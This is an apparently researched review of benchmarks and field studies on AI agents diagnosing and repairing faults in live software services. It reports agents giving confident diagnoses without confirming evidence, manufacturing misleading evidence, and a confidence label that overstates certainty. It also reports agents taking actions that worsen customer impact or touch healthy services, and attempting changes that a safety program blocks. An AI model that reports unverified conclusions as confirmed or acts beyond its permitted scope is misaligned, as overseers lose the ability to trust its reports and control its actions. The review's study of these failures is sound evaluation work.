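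The scores also don't show how much the answers vary from run to run. With Luna, Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on the same cases, and about a third of the cases were right in some runs and wrong in others. With Sol, only 7 to 8% of cases varied this way. A team with a weaker model could run it twice and treat disagreement as a warning. That check becomes less useful as the model improves, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes recur in every run. The published averages imply that about half of Luna's wrong answers were in cases it got wrong every time, compared with most of Sol's.

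When a node was at fault, the agents mentioned it in 85 to 90% of runs but often blamed a pod or service running on it. A reviewer who reads past the first line of the report has a chance of catching the mistake.

### How a fixed procedure misses a silent service

Bi and colleagues work through one case with the different methods, using Luna wherever a method needs a model. The front end of an online shop calls a cart service, which calls an inventory service. A fault has left the inventory service with no pods, so it refuses every connection from the cart. Its traffic drops from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, so it reports no errors. Meanwhile the cart's error rate rises from 1.7% to 32.5%, which makes the cart look like the faulty service. Only the cart's log, which fills with messages saying that inventory refused the connection, shows where the fault is.

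Flow-of-Action described the problem as a "microservice incident", which matched a generic procedure. It checks abnormal metrics, incoming requests and traces, but has no step for reading logs. After one round, the agent named the cart as the cause. Another hand-crafted agent, mABC, follows the chain of calls down from the alert and examines the requests that each service receives. The inventory service was receiving no requests by the minute mABC examined, and mABC also stopped at the cart. The best statistical method, which looks for metrics that rise unusually far, ranked the collapse in inventory's traffic 372nd out of 373.

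The SQL agent began with the same symptom but chose each query after seeing the previous result. It counted failed calls, which led it to the cart. It then searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines about refused connections to inventory. To test that lead, it checked inventory's traffic and found that it had fallen to zero. Codex compared every component before and during the fault. It found that inventory had served requests until 01:59:22 and that the refusals began one second later.

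Whoever writes a procedure has to guess where the evidence will be, and here the guess was wrong. A person following a runbook without a log step could make the same mistake. An experienced engineer might notice that activity from inventory had stopped and abandon the runbook, but the study included no engineers. GPT-5's mistake with the gaps in the graph was similar, since in both cases the decisive evidence was that something had stopped happening.

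One case can't prove that fixed procedures cause the lower scores. Bi and colleagues also measured the share of each agent's model calls that its program had fixed in advance, which was zero for the simple harnesses and between 10 and 100% for the hand-crafted agents. But hand-crafted agents with a smaller share of fixed calls were not consistently more accurate. One-shot also complicates the explanation, because fixed rules select everything its model reads, yet it beat the best hand-crafted agent on average. Those rules include logs, so accuracy may depend on how much evidence reaches the model rather than on whether fixed rules or the model select it. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test would remove the fixed steps from one agent and compare the results.

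### Correct answers without enough evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without having confirmed it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 754 cases on two demonstration applications, an online shop and a larger train-ticket service. Both run on Kubernetes, software that manages pods across many machines. The researchers injected each fault into a live test system, confirmed that it had the intended effect and recorded the output of twelve diagnostic tools. An agent then chose which tools to use and received the recorded output, so every model investigated the same incident.

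A diagnosis counts as correct only if it identifies both the right component and the right type of fault. The researchers also listed the facts needed to confirm each diagnosis, allowing for different ways to establish them. In one case, a Kubernetes shipping service was set to find pods labelled "shipping_service", but its pods were labelled "shippingservice". To confirm the mismatch, an agent has to see that the service has no pods attached and then compare the two labels, either by looking up each one or by reading a configuration file that contains both.

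One agent saw that the service had no pods attached and checked which label the service selected. It correctly reported a label mismatch without looking at the labels on the pods. Those two observations would also fit a service whose pods had all been shut down, another of the benchmark's 57 fault types.

GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis in 68% of cases on both the shop and the ticket applications. In 33.1% of shop cases and 29.4% of ticket cases, it was correct but had not collected the evidence to confirm its diagnosis. These cases made up 49% and 43% of its correct diagnoses. The researchers audited 100 such investigations by three models to check whether their list of required facts had left out valid ways to confirm the cause. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other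 5, it had confirmed the cause in a valid way that the list had missed.

A confirmed diagnosis and a lucky guess can look identical to a reviewer. In another case, an agent correctly reported that the ticket application's login service was using the wrong port (a numbered connection point) for its database. The agent had seen that port 34001 refused connections, but it had never looked up the port the database actually used, 3306. Port 34001 would also have refused connections if it had been the correct setting and the database had been down. An engineer who approved the same diagnosis in that situation would have changed a correct setting.

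The evidence would also help a reviewer judge how far to trust a diagnosis. The published shares imply the following for GPT-5:

| | Correct when the evidence was complete | Correct when it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 90% | 54% |
| Train tickets | 96% | 49% |

Part of this difference probably comes from easy cases, where both the evidence and the answer are easy to find. A reviewer also doesn't have the researchers' list and must work out what is missing, which requires knowing which other faults could produce the same symptoms. Experience should help with that, although Wang and colleagues did not test it.

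Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, collected all the evidence it needed in about 55% of the shop cases but still got roughly four in ten of those wrong. Agents can also create misleading evidence. Some tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the incident. A reviewer who checked only that the connection had failed would miss the mistake, because she would need to look at the command to see it.

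The harness affects how much evidence an agent collects. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in Codex and in a basic harness that alternates between reasoning and using a tool. On the ticket application, Codex collected complete evidence in 81% of cases, compared with 38% for the basic harness, and its accuracy was 67%, compared with 55%. It also processed about 60% more text. This agrees with the good results for Codex in RCAtlas and suggests that teams can reduce unconfirmed diagnoses without waiting for a better model.

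Written procedures helped less. Bi and colleagues had suggested offering them to a model as optional guidance. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, giving three models runbook-style advice drawn from earlier successful diagnoses. Average accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, and one model's accuracy on the shop fell from 70% to 63%. Examples of complete past investigations raised the average on the shop from 70% to 79% but lowered it slightly on the ticket application. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so advice from an old incident may suggest the wrong cause.

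GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Wang and colleagues did not test any GPT-6 generation models. Newer models may leave fewer gaps, but higher accuracy scores alone would not show this, because a correct answer can hide a gap.

### What the tests supply in advance

All three benchmarks begin after someone has done part of an on-call engineer's work. ARFBench uses graphs that engineers had already picked out as relevant, and the correct answer is always among the options. In RCAtlas, the model receives the period of the incident, an earlier healthy period and a list of every component that could be at fault. In Cloud-OpsBench, the model receives a description of the failure and lists of the components and fault types it may name.

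The choice of time window can determine whether a diagnosis succeeds. In the price-service example, memory starts to fill when the new release goes out, but the alert might come hours later. If the engineer compares the minutes before the alert with the minutes after it, both periods contain the leak and the change may look small. She has to think of looking back to the day before. RCAtlas removes this problem by design. It excluded 69 of the 542 cases screened because the period before the fault wasn't clean or another fault was close by, and 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault.

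Scores also depend heavily on the test. On ITBench-AA, another benchmark for incident work, Artificial Analysis found that the highest score was 47%, by Claude Opus 4.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. A company therefore can't treat Sol's 87% in RCAtlas as a general success rate for AI diagnosis or use it to predict results on its own systems.

Sol's first answer with Codex was wrong in 13% of the RCAtlas cases. In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 solved none of the hardest ticket cases, which were slowdowns that left every pod looking healthy. Neither benchmark has a human baseline, so these results don't show that an engineer would do better.

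Almost every case in RCAtlas and Cloud-OpsBench also has a single root cause; only three of the 90 in RCAtlas have two. An agent can therefore usually stop once it finds one good explanation for the symptoms. On a live service, a second fault may be causing some of the same symptoms, and someone still has to carry out the repair, so stopping there could leave customers without service.

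## Operating a live service under overlapping faults

In two benchmarks, agents had to repair faults on a live system with no person approving their actions. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) usually gave agents one failure at a time, and the best agent repaired 78.5% of them. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty faults within an hour, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of them. The heavier load is one likely reason for the drop, but the benchmarks also used different models and allowed different amounts of time for a repair.

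### One failure at a time

SREGym has 90 problems on live applications managed by Kubernetes. The agent can read telemetry and run commands that change the system. It submits a written diagnosis and then attempts a repair, with a 30-minute limit. An AI model marks the diagnosis against a nine-question checklist, and its verdict matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

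Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed 72.6% of the failures correctly. Stratus, an agent built for site reliability work, achieved the 78.5% repair rate. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code also had the highest rate of correct diagnosis and successful repair in the same run, at 60.7%.

Depending on the agent, 68 to 89% of correct diagnoses led to a successful repair. Agents also repaired 22 to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. Sometimes they matched a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work, and sometimes they saw the failure persisted and tried something else. A successful repair is weak evidence that the agent's explanation was right, so an engineer should check the explanation before copying it into a postmortem.

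The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks had left out. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of these 13. In one of them, a failing disk returned occasional read errors. Three agents tried this problem three times each, and none named the disk as a possible cause or proposed checking it.

Others were metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the event that overloaded it has passed. Clark and colleagues created one in a hotel-booking application by setting a 50-millisecond timeout on requests and allowing 30 retries. A brief shortage of processor time made many requests time out together, and their retries kept the system too busy to recover. In these failures, agents usually found the bad setting but almost never found the resource limit that had left the system vulnerable.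 None explained how the two interacted.

Agents also tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly. In one problem, a database had been given an invalid password, and a service that depended on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed the service's low memory limit, including one that had mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause. When the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances, every agent's diagnosis score fell, with Claude Code's dropping from 72.6% to 62.6%. Clark and colleagues expect that a human engineer would pursue several explanations at once, but no engineers attempted the problems.

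### Sixty faults in an hour

In SRE-Marathon, an agent usually faces several unrelated faults at once. The agent operates one of three demonstration applications (two online shops and a train-ticket service) while simulated customers use the application. Over 60 minutes, a program injects about sixty faults at an increasing rate, removing each after four to twelve minutes. The run then continues for 30 minutes without new faults. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of 10 or 11.

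Some of the faults are ordinary-looking code changes that passed the service's own tests. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects everything that costs less than a dollar. Other faults are wrong settings, failed deployments or broken network connections.

The benchmark starts the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work. The agent receives all the alerts so far and has a workspace where it can keep notes between turns. Nobody tells it when a fault begins or which alerts belong together. It can restart services, roll them back, change settings or deploy a code patch. A separate program blocks forbidden actions, such as reading protected passwords.

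For each fault, the agent can earn credit at three stages:

- **Correlation (*a*):** the agent reports an incident that contains at least one alert attributable to the fault. Each reported incident can count for only one fault.
- **Localization (*b*):** the agent names both the faulty service and the responsible artifact, such as a piece of code or a setting.
- **Repair (*c*):** the agent acts on an affected service, and the system recovers and stays healthy before the benchmark removes the fault.

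Each of these values is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With *N* faults in the run, the score is:

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) × Σ (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

The score uses products to enforce the order, so a repair earns nothing unless the agent has also correlated and located the fault. If the agent attempts a forbidden action at any point, *d* is 1, which halves the score. Otherwise, *d* is 0.

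Suppose an agent faces 60 faults, correlates 45, locates 30 of those and repairs 1 of those 30. It scores 100 × (45 + 30 + 1)/(3 × 60), or 42.2, even though it handled only one fault from start to finish. The other 59 lasted until the benchmark removed them.

### A runbook in second place

The best real result looks much like this example. The table shows results for a selection of the methods, averaged over the three applications. User impact is the amount of customer traffic that failed or was slow, as a percentage of the amount in a run where nobody intervened. A value above 100% means customers were worse off than with no action.

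| Method | Model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Score | User impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 | 92.1% |
| Runbook | none | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.6 | 92.8% |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 | 86.9% |
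| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 23.5 | 150.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 | 85.6% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 | 80.7% |

The runbook uses no language model. It groups alerts by the service they name and looks up each type of alert in a fixed table. If too many requests fail, it rolls the service back, and if a container keeps restarting, it restarts the whole service. It scored higher than every method that used Luna and repaired the largest share of faults, though that share was only 2.4%, or about four faults across the three applications. Tian and colleagues wrote both the alert rules and the runbook's table, so the two may match better than they would at a real company.

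Keep-agent uses an open-source rule engine to group alerts, and a model then makes one diagnosis and repair plan per turn. RAG makes the same kind of plan but leaves the grouping to the model. With Kimi K2.5, RAG correlated 42.6% of the faults, compared with 77.5% for Keep-agent. In the RCAtlas diagnosis tests, by contrast, agents with a fixed design did worse than simple harnesses. Keep-agent's fixed rules group alerts without restricting what evidence the model sees, which may be why they help.

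An agent can earn a lot of credit for correlation without understanding the faults. ORBIT, which Tian and colleagues built for the benchmark, uses ordinary code to open an incident for each alert signal before it consults the model. This step alone earned 25.6 points, although ORBIT did not locate or repair any faults with Kimi.

Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model left customers worse off than doing nothing, if the user-impact figures are taken at face value. RAG with Kimi was the worst, with 1.5 times as much degraded traffic as the run without intervention. It carried out 68 actions, and 47% of them did not touch a service with a live fault, so it could well have caused damage.

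The smaller differences are less convincing. ORBIT never changed anything on the live system, so its user impact should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with Kimi. OpsMem, another agent, carried out only five actions in three runs with Kimi, and its user impact was 124.3%. Five bad actions could do that much harm, but traffic and faults may also have unfolded differently between runs. The benchmark has only one no-action recording per application and schedule for comparison.

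The ranking is uncertain too, because each method had only one run per application. On one of the shops, ReAct's score ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three fault schedules. The low repair rate is more certain, because all ten methods had low rates with both models.

### The right service and the wrong repair

In one run on the Astronomy Shop application, a service had a bad image tag, the label Kubernetes uses to select which build of a program to start. The correct remedy was a rollback. Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two configuration changes that had no effect. It then tried to change the deployment file, but the benchmark's safety program rejected the change. Claude Code reached the rollback at minute 52, and the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the repair could take effect.

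Keep-agent faced the same type of fault in the other shop, Online Boutique, while four other faults were active. The fault began at minute 62, and Keep-agent rolled the service back at minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault. If recovery in the Astronomy Shop also took up to five minutes, Claude Code would have needed to start its rollback by about minute 49.

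Other agents also reached the right service without fixing it. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, 44 of them on services with live faults that it never repaired. Keep-agent more often failed to act at all. With Kimi, it located 34% of the faults but took no action on the faulty service.

As faults accumulated, most agents wrote more reports but made few additional repairs. ReAct's reporting calls rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per turn, while its calls to read telemetry rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. During a large outage, an on-call engineer would have had far more reports to read without a matching increase in evidence.

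Other tests besides SRE-Marathon show a gap between diagnosis and repair, though its size depends heavily on the test. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites the R2Act study, in which 39.5 to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In SREGym, the equivalent failure rate was 11 to 32%.

### How much the conditions explain

SREGym and SRE-Marathon differ in more than the number of faults:

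| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Active faults | Usually one; a few problems combine several | About six on average, up to 11 |
| Start of the work | The agent is assigned a failure | The agent must recognise faults from alerts |
| Time for a repair | Up to 30 minutes for the problem | Four to twelve minutes before the fault disappears |
| Correct diagnosis | An AI model applies a checklist | Service and artifact must match the answer exactly |
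| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |

SREGym and SRE-Marathon both tested Kimi K2.5. With that model, Stratus repaired about 40% of the failures in SREGym, but no method repaired more than 2.3% of the faults in SRE-Marathon. A weak model therefore can't fully explain the low repair rate in SRE-Marathon. The agents built around the model were different, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of load.

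The time limit must account for some of the drop. With Kimi, the methods that correlated many faults typically took 146 to 189 seconds to report one. If a fault lasts four minutes, that leaves 51 to 94 seconds to choose a repair, carry it out and wait for the service to recover. The shortest faults were probably almost impossible to repair in time.

The harness also put some agents at a disadvantage. In RCAtlas, Codex did well by writing its own analysis programs. It couldn't do that here because Tian and colleagues disabled its shell so that every action would pass through the benchmark's tools.

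They also ran ReAct with Kimi under lighter pressure, with five or ten faults that stayed until the end of the run:

| Faults in the run | Repaired | Correlated, located and repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

The same agent and model could repair faults when there were fewer of them and they didn't vanish. Tian and colleagues treat this contrast as qualitative because both conditions changed together, along with the fault schedule and the interval between turns. The score also depends little on repair. ReAct repaired half of the faults in the five-fault runs and scored 38.9, while Keep-agent scored higher in the full test with only 1.7% repaired. Most of ReAct's repairs earned no credit because it hadn't also correlated and located the fault. A company choosing an agent should therefore look at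 the repair column before the total.

### Stronger models

Tian and colleagues chose two inexpensive models, with a budget of less than $8 per run, because operations teams process large volumes of alerts. They acknowledge that more capable models are available. Within that budget, spending more did not improve results. Keep-agent's winning runs with Kimi cost an average of $0.72, while ReAct's cost $4.02.

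The closest evidence on stronger models comes from Incident-Arena, which has 20 repair tasks on live business applications. The agent gets one hour for each incident. After it finishes, a program monitors the service under fresh traffic for three minutes and checks that the repair lasts, for instance by restarting the service. The program also checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact, so an agent that clears a backlog by deleting the queued work fails.

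Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness, and the best passed 64.3% of the time. That is lower than Stratus's 78.5% in SREGym, but the checks are stricter and the tasks' creators targeted known weaknesses of leading models. The leading models may well do better than Kimi or Luna in SRE-Marathon, but Incident-Arena can't show by how much, because its agents handle one incident at a time, with an hour for each.

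### The missing human baseline

No engineer took part in SRE-Marathon, and its load is far beyond what companies expect one person to handle. Google's *Being On-Call* sets a maximum of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because each takes an average of six hours. At that rate, sixty incidents would fill thirty shifts. The six hours include the postmortem and fixing bugs, so an engineer may restore service much sooner. Working alone, though, she would probably also fail to repair most of sixty faults before they disappeared, and in an outage that large she would call in colleagues.

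SRE-Marathon has no human comparison, but DBA-Bench, a database benchmark, does. Fu and colleagues report that human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated method repaired 17.9%. They give only these two percentages, however, and a result for PostgreSQL databases may not carry over to a whole service with several faults at once.

Experienced engineers may have an advantage because they remember earlier incidents. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) argues that operators rely on such knowledge, while each current agent is like "a freshly hired on-call engineer for a single incident". The agents in SRE-Marathon repaired almost nothing even with a workspace for notes, but ninety minutes of notes can't replace years of working with the same system.

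Agents can also gain from practice. In *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrote its own harness as it worked. On 20 SREGym incidents held back for testing, its median diagnosis time was 35% shorter than that of the same agent without this ability, with about the same accuracy. Experienced engineers' advantage may therefore shrink, at least in speed.

For now, the results are a good reason not to leave inexpensive agents like these in sole charge of a service with several faults. They also suggest that an engineer who approves an agent's actions should judge the remedy separately from the diagnosis. If Claude Code had needed approval in the Astronomy Shop, its reviewer could have agreed about which service was at fault but refused the first configuration change, because a rollback would restore the previous version, which had worked.

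## On-call engineers working with an AI agent

The benchmarks leave out the engineer who reads an agent's report and decides what to do about it, but two small field studies include engineers in that role. In one, eight on-call engineers worked for 17 weeks with an agent that commented on their tickets and suggested runbook updates. In the other, six engineers gave interviews about reports from ARGUS, a diagnostic agent. Neither study measured how many wrong suggestions the engineers accepted, so the individual cases are more informative than the totals.

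### Seventeen weeks with a runbook agent

In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) gave their agent to a team that runs an online data-reporting service. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Whenever an alarm or a customer opened a ticket, the agent consulted the runbook, searched the logs if necessary and posted an assessment, typically within 36 seconds, but the engineers still made the decisions.

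In the second phase, the system also reviewed each ticket after an engineer had resolved it. It compared the agent's first assessment with what the engineer had actually done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook and suggested an edit. An engineer could turn the suggestion into a pull request for a colleague to review. D'Antonio and Xie describe two eight-week phases, but their results for the second cover nine weeks. Their weekly figures add up as follows:

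| | Phase 1: assessments only | Phase 2: assessments and suggested edits |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook updates submitted | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Average days to resolve an alarm ticket | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |

D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in resolution times. The weekly average for alarm tickets fell during the first phase, from 12.9 days in week 3 to 0.7 in week 8, but the averages for the second phase as a whole were slightly higher than for the first. The study has no control group and no figures from before the agent was introduced, so it can't show whether the agent made the team faster or slower.

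The suggested edits were meant to increase runbook updates, but the team submitted fewer. The paper's text gives 28 updates for the whole study, but its tables add up to 49. The drop could have happened even if the suggestions were useful. The runbook had already grown by almost a quarter in the first phase, so fewer gaps may have remained. The number of tickets also doubled, which left less time for documentation, and one fault can open several tickets.

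D'Antonio and Xie write that engineers accepted most suggestions, but they give no counts of accepted, edited or rejected ones. The system reviewed every resolved ticket, and the team submitted about one update for every seven tickets. Readers can't work out the acceptance rate from this, because some reviews found no gap and the paper doesn't include the number that did. In the one rejection the paper describes, the agent had copied a step from another service's runbook and directed engineers to a log file that didn't exist. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that human review kept all incorrect information out of the runbook. But they could know only about the errors somebody caught, and they don't report rechecking the accepted edits.

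Evidence from eight engineers on one team can show that such a system is workable in production and give examples of how it fails, but not how often it fails or how much time it saves, especially since their team had developed the service and they may have needed less help than others. Google has better evidence on speed because it compared incidents with and without an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause. The hypothesis reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Google doesn't publish the number of incidents or how often the hypothesis was wrong.

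### Trust in the diagnosis but not the fix

Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built ARGUS, an agent that investigates Kubernetes incidents but can't change anything. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and posts its report in the chat channel where engineers already discuss incidents. The report gives a probable cause, the evidence for it, recommended fixes and a confidence label. The researchers injected ten faults into a test cluster and ran ARGUS once on each. It named the correct root cause every time. They then showed a selection of the reports to six on-call engineers at the company where they had developed it.

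All six used the diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One would "fully trust" the report if it left the fixes out, because it would then describe only what was happening. This distinction is sensible because an engineer can check a diagnosis against the cluster without changing anything, and ARGUS labels the source of each piece of evidence. A fix is a prediction about what will happen next, and testing it on a live system can cause further damage.

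Some of the suggested fixes were also bad. In one test, a service specified an image (the packaged copy of a program that Kubernetes runs) with a tag that didn't exist. The image came from Docker Hub, a public registry, but ARGUS suggested a command that searches Amazon's registry. In another, it recommended inspecting the connection to Vault, which stores passwords and keys, although nothing in its evidence involved Vault. Two raters had given both suggestions full marks, but an experienced on-call engineer, brought in to settle disagreements, lowered the scores.

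The difference between diagnoses and fixes is smaller in the scores than in the interviews. Eight of the ten diagnoses and seven of the ten sets of fixes got full marks, although two sets of fixes failed outright and no diagnosis did. The engineers trusted the diagnoses, but nobody tested whether they would catch a wrong one by giving them a mix of right and wrong diagnoses to judge. They may trust the diagnoses a little too much. In a third test, ARGUS named the right pod but missed a reference to a configuration file, and both raters overlooked the omission.

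### The image that a policy had deleted

One of the engineers described a real incident in which a job failed because Kubernetes couldn't pull its image. ARGUS reported this correctly but couldn't identify why the image was missing, because it had no connection to AWS. A lifecycle policy, a rule that deletes images automatically, had removed it from Amazon's registry.

The report was accurate but contained no warning that its explanation stopped short of the cause. ARGUS lists failed queries, such as those it lacks permission to run, in a section that the chat program collapses by default. But a system that ARGUS has never been connected to produces no failed query. An engineer who relied on the report might upload the image again and get the job running, only for the policy to delete the image again.

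Access to AWS would solve this particular problem, and the engineers named it as the most valuable addition. They could name it because they knew the registry existed and had its own rules. Another engineer in the study used the same knowledge during an investigation. ARGUS had shortened the search by reporting a missing image, and this engineer then skipped the usual Kubernetes checks and went straight to the AWS console.

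### What "Very High" confidence meant

ARGUS calculates its confidence label with a fixed rule. In an earlier version the model rated its own confidence, and its ratings for the same fault varied between runs. The rule starts with the share of data queries that succeeded:

*R* = (successful queries) / (all queries)

It also counts how many of three kinds of background material matched the alert: runbooks, similar past incidents and notes about the affected subsystem. If every query succeeded and at least two kinds matched, the label is "Very High". If between 60% and 100% of queries succeeded and at least one kind matched, it is "High". The rule doesn't test whether the diagnosis is right. ARGUS could make six successful queries and get the "Very High" label even if the decisive evidence was in a system it couldn't query.

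The rule labels seven of the ten test diagnoses "Very High" and three "High". The raters and adjudicator considered two diagnoses only partly correct, and both are labelled "Very High". All three labelled "High" were fully correct. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in these cases a higher label did not mean a more accurate diagnosis.

Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or considered it harmful. Senja and colleagues explain that those who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct, but the label described the evidence gathering. The misreading is understandable because people usually take "confidence" to mean confidence in a claim, in this case the root cause. One engineer worried that a high label shown too early would "guide the team into the wrong direction". A report could avoid the misunderstanding by giving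 the facts behind the label, such as "six of six queries succeeded; no access to AWS".

*Log-Insight* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that shows, beside each clue, the percentage of error logs and of success logs that contain it. Engineers can check both figures in the log database. They were hesitant at first to act on AI summaries during outages, but the operations team later said they adopted the tool mainly because they could verify individual clues.

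An agent's output is hardest to check on unfamiliar systems, where it also saves the most time. The engineers estimated that ARGUS saved 20 to 30 minutes on faults in an unfamiliar messaging system, compared with two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes faults. One engineer, who had joined three months earlier, could identify the next step in a subsystem that was new to them. But a newcomer is less likely to notice that ARGUS's report has left something out. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) tended to defer to agents in areas they didn't know. One said of an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model."

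### Keeping responders on the same page

A large incident involves several people, who each have to know what the others are doing. In his blog post *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), Lorin Hochstein argues that AI tools for operations neglect this coordination.

Each responder knows only part of the system. If a database is overloaded, the team that owns it can see that the queries have changed, but only the team sending the queries can explain why. A person working alone is also prone to fixate on one explanation even though it is leading nowhere. A colleague can interrupt this by asking, "How do you know it isn't something else?" Hochstein has seen coding agents fixate too, and is convinced no single agent will ever be free of the problem. Because a company must recover from every incident, he concludes that some incidents will always need several responders,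 whether people, agents or both.

Engineers responding to an incident together need what Hochstein calls common ground, an up-to-date understanding that they all share. Suppose one engineer turns off a feature to test her theory while another restarts a server to test his. If errors fall and neither knows what the other did, both may think they have found the cause. An incident manager prevents this by keeping track of who is testing what and telling the others. An AI tool can summarise the situation when someone who has just joined asks, but the summary soon goes out of date. To do the manager's job, an agent would have to notice when responders were struggling and step in without being asked.

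Benchmarks by Wang and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues found that today's agents fixate. In a 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described a recurring example from live incidents. The company's servers store intermediate results for text a model has already processed. If they lose this cache, they must process the text again, so the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and the company needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He said a newcomer to the team would immediately accept Claude's explanation.

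Palcuie also described an incident in which the agent had the wider view. On New Year's Eve, Claude's service began returning errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. It found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same short period from the same email template, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors, reported a bug and never called the team that handles account abuse. The two stories show that an engineer and an agent can each stop the other from fixating, but Palcuie chose them for a talk, so they can't show which kind of incident is more common.

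### Agents that coordinate incidents

Hochstein acknowledged that someone might already be automating coordination without his knowing. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes AI agents doing something close to this when the systems that build and test the company's software fail. One agent assigns subagents to investigate different sources in parallel, such as logs, metrics and recent code, and combines their findings into a situation report. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Another agent collects the state of all current incidents in a channel that anyone at the company can read, and Claude writes daily and weekly summaries for the engineers who take over.

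The agent goes beyond the passive summary Hochstein criticised, because it posts reports without being asked. In one case, an engineer asked a colleague to undo a change, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that errors had returned to normal. But Anthropic gives no example of the agent noticing that two people held conflicting beliefs or that someone was stuck. The engineers supply new hypotheses and redirect the investigation themselves. The article also promotes a product and doesn't measure whether responders understood the situation better.

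Google does more to coordinate responders' actions than their understanding of an incident. Before its agents change anything, a separate program checks whether another action is already under way, which could prevent two responders from undoing each other's work. When an agent can't find a cause, it posts its whole investigation for the engineer who takes over. This saves her from starting again, but if she continues the agent's line of investigation, she may fixate on the same explanation.

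Research on teams of agents offers less support than its titles suggest. In *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025), the agents are three successive prompts to one very small model. The first produces a diagnosis, the second plans a repair based on that diagnosis, even if it is wrong, and the third assesses the plan's risks. *AutoBnB-RAG* (2025) compares team structures, but in a simulated security game.

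A better defence against fixation is to have agents work separately. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for faults in heavy-vehicle software in which several AI analysts investigate the same failure with different methods. Each must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. The system treats agreement between analysts as corroboration, which is reasonable if they reached the answer in different ways. But analysts that use the same model and data can share a mistake. For example, three agents without AWS access could all agree that an image was missing, but none would find the policy that deleted it.

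### What better data access could replace

Part of an experienced engineer's advantage is knowledge that nobody has recorded. In the runbook study, an internal library caused a failure that no document covered. The agent offered a loosely related runbook about dependency problems, which didn't help. The on-call engineer solved the incident "via intuition", in D'Antonio and Xie's words, and then wrote a new runbook for the agent to find next time. Experience also helps engineers recognise faults. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* points out that an engineer who has seen a type of fault before can go directly to the likely cause.

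A memory of past incidents could therefore replace part of this experience if it is accurate. Anthropic's on-call agent automatically adds an entry to a file of lessons after each incident and reads the file before the next investigation. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own feedback directly, because that feedback can lead it to repeat a bad suggestion. Palcuie wants people to check AI-written postmortems before anyone shares them, and his team tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure.

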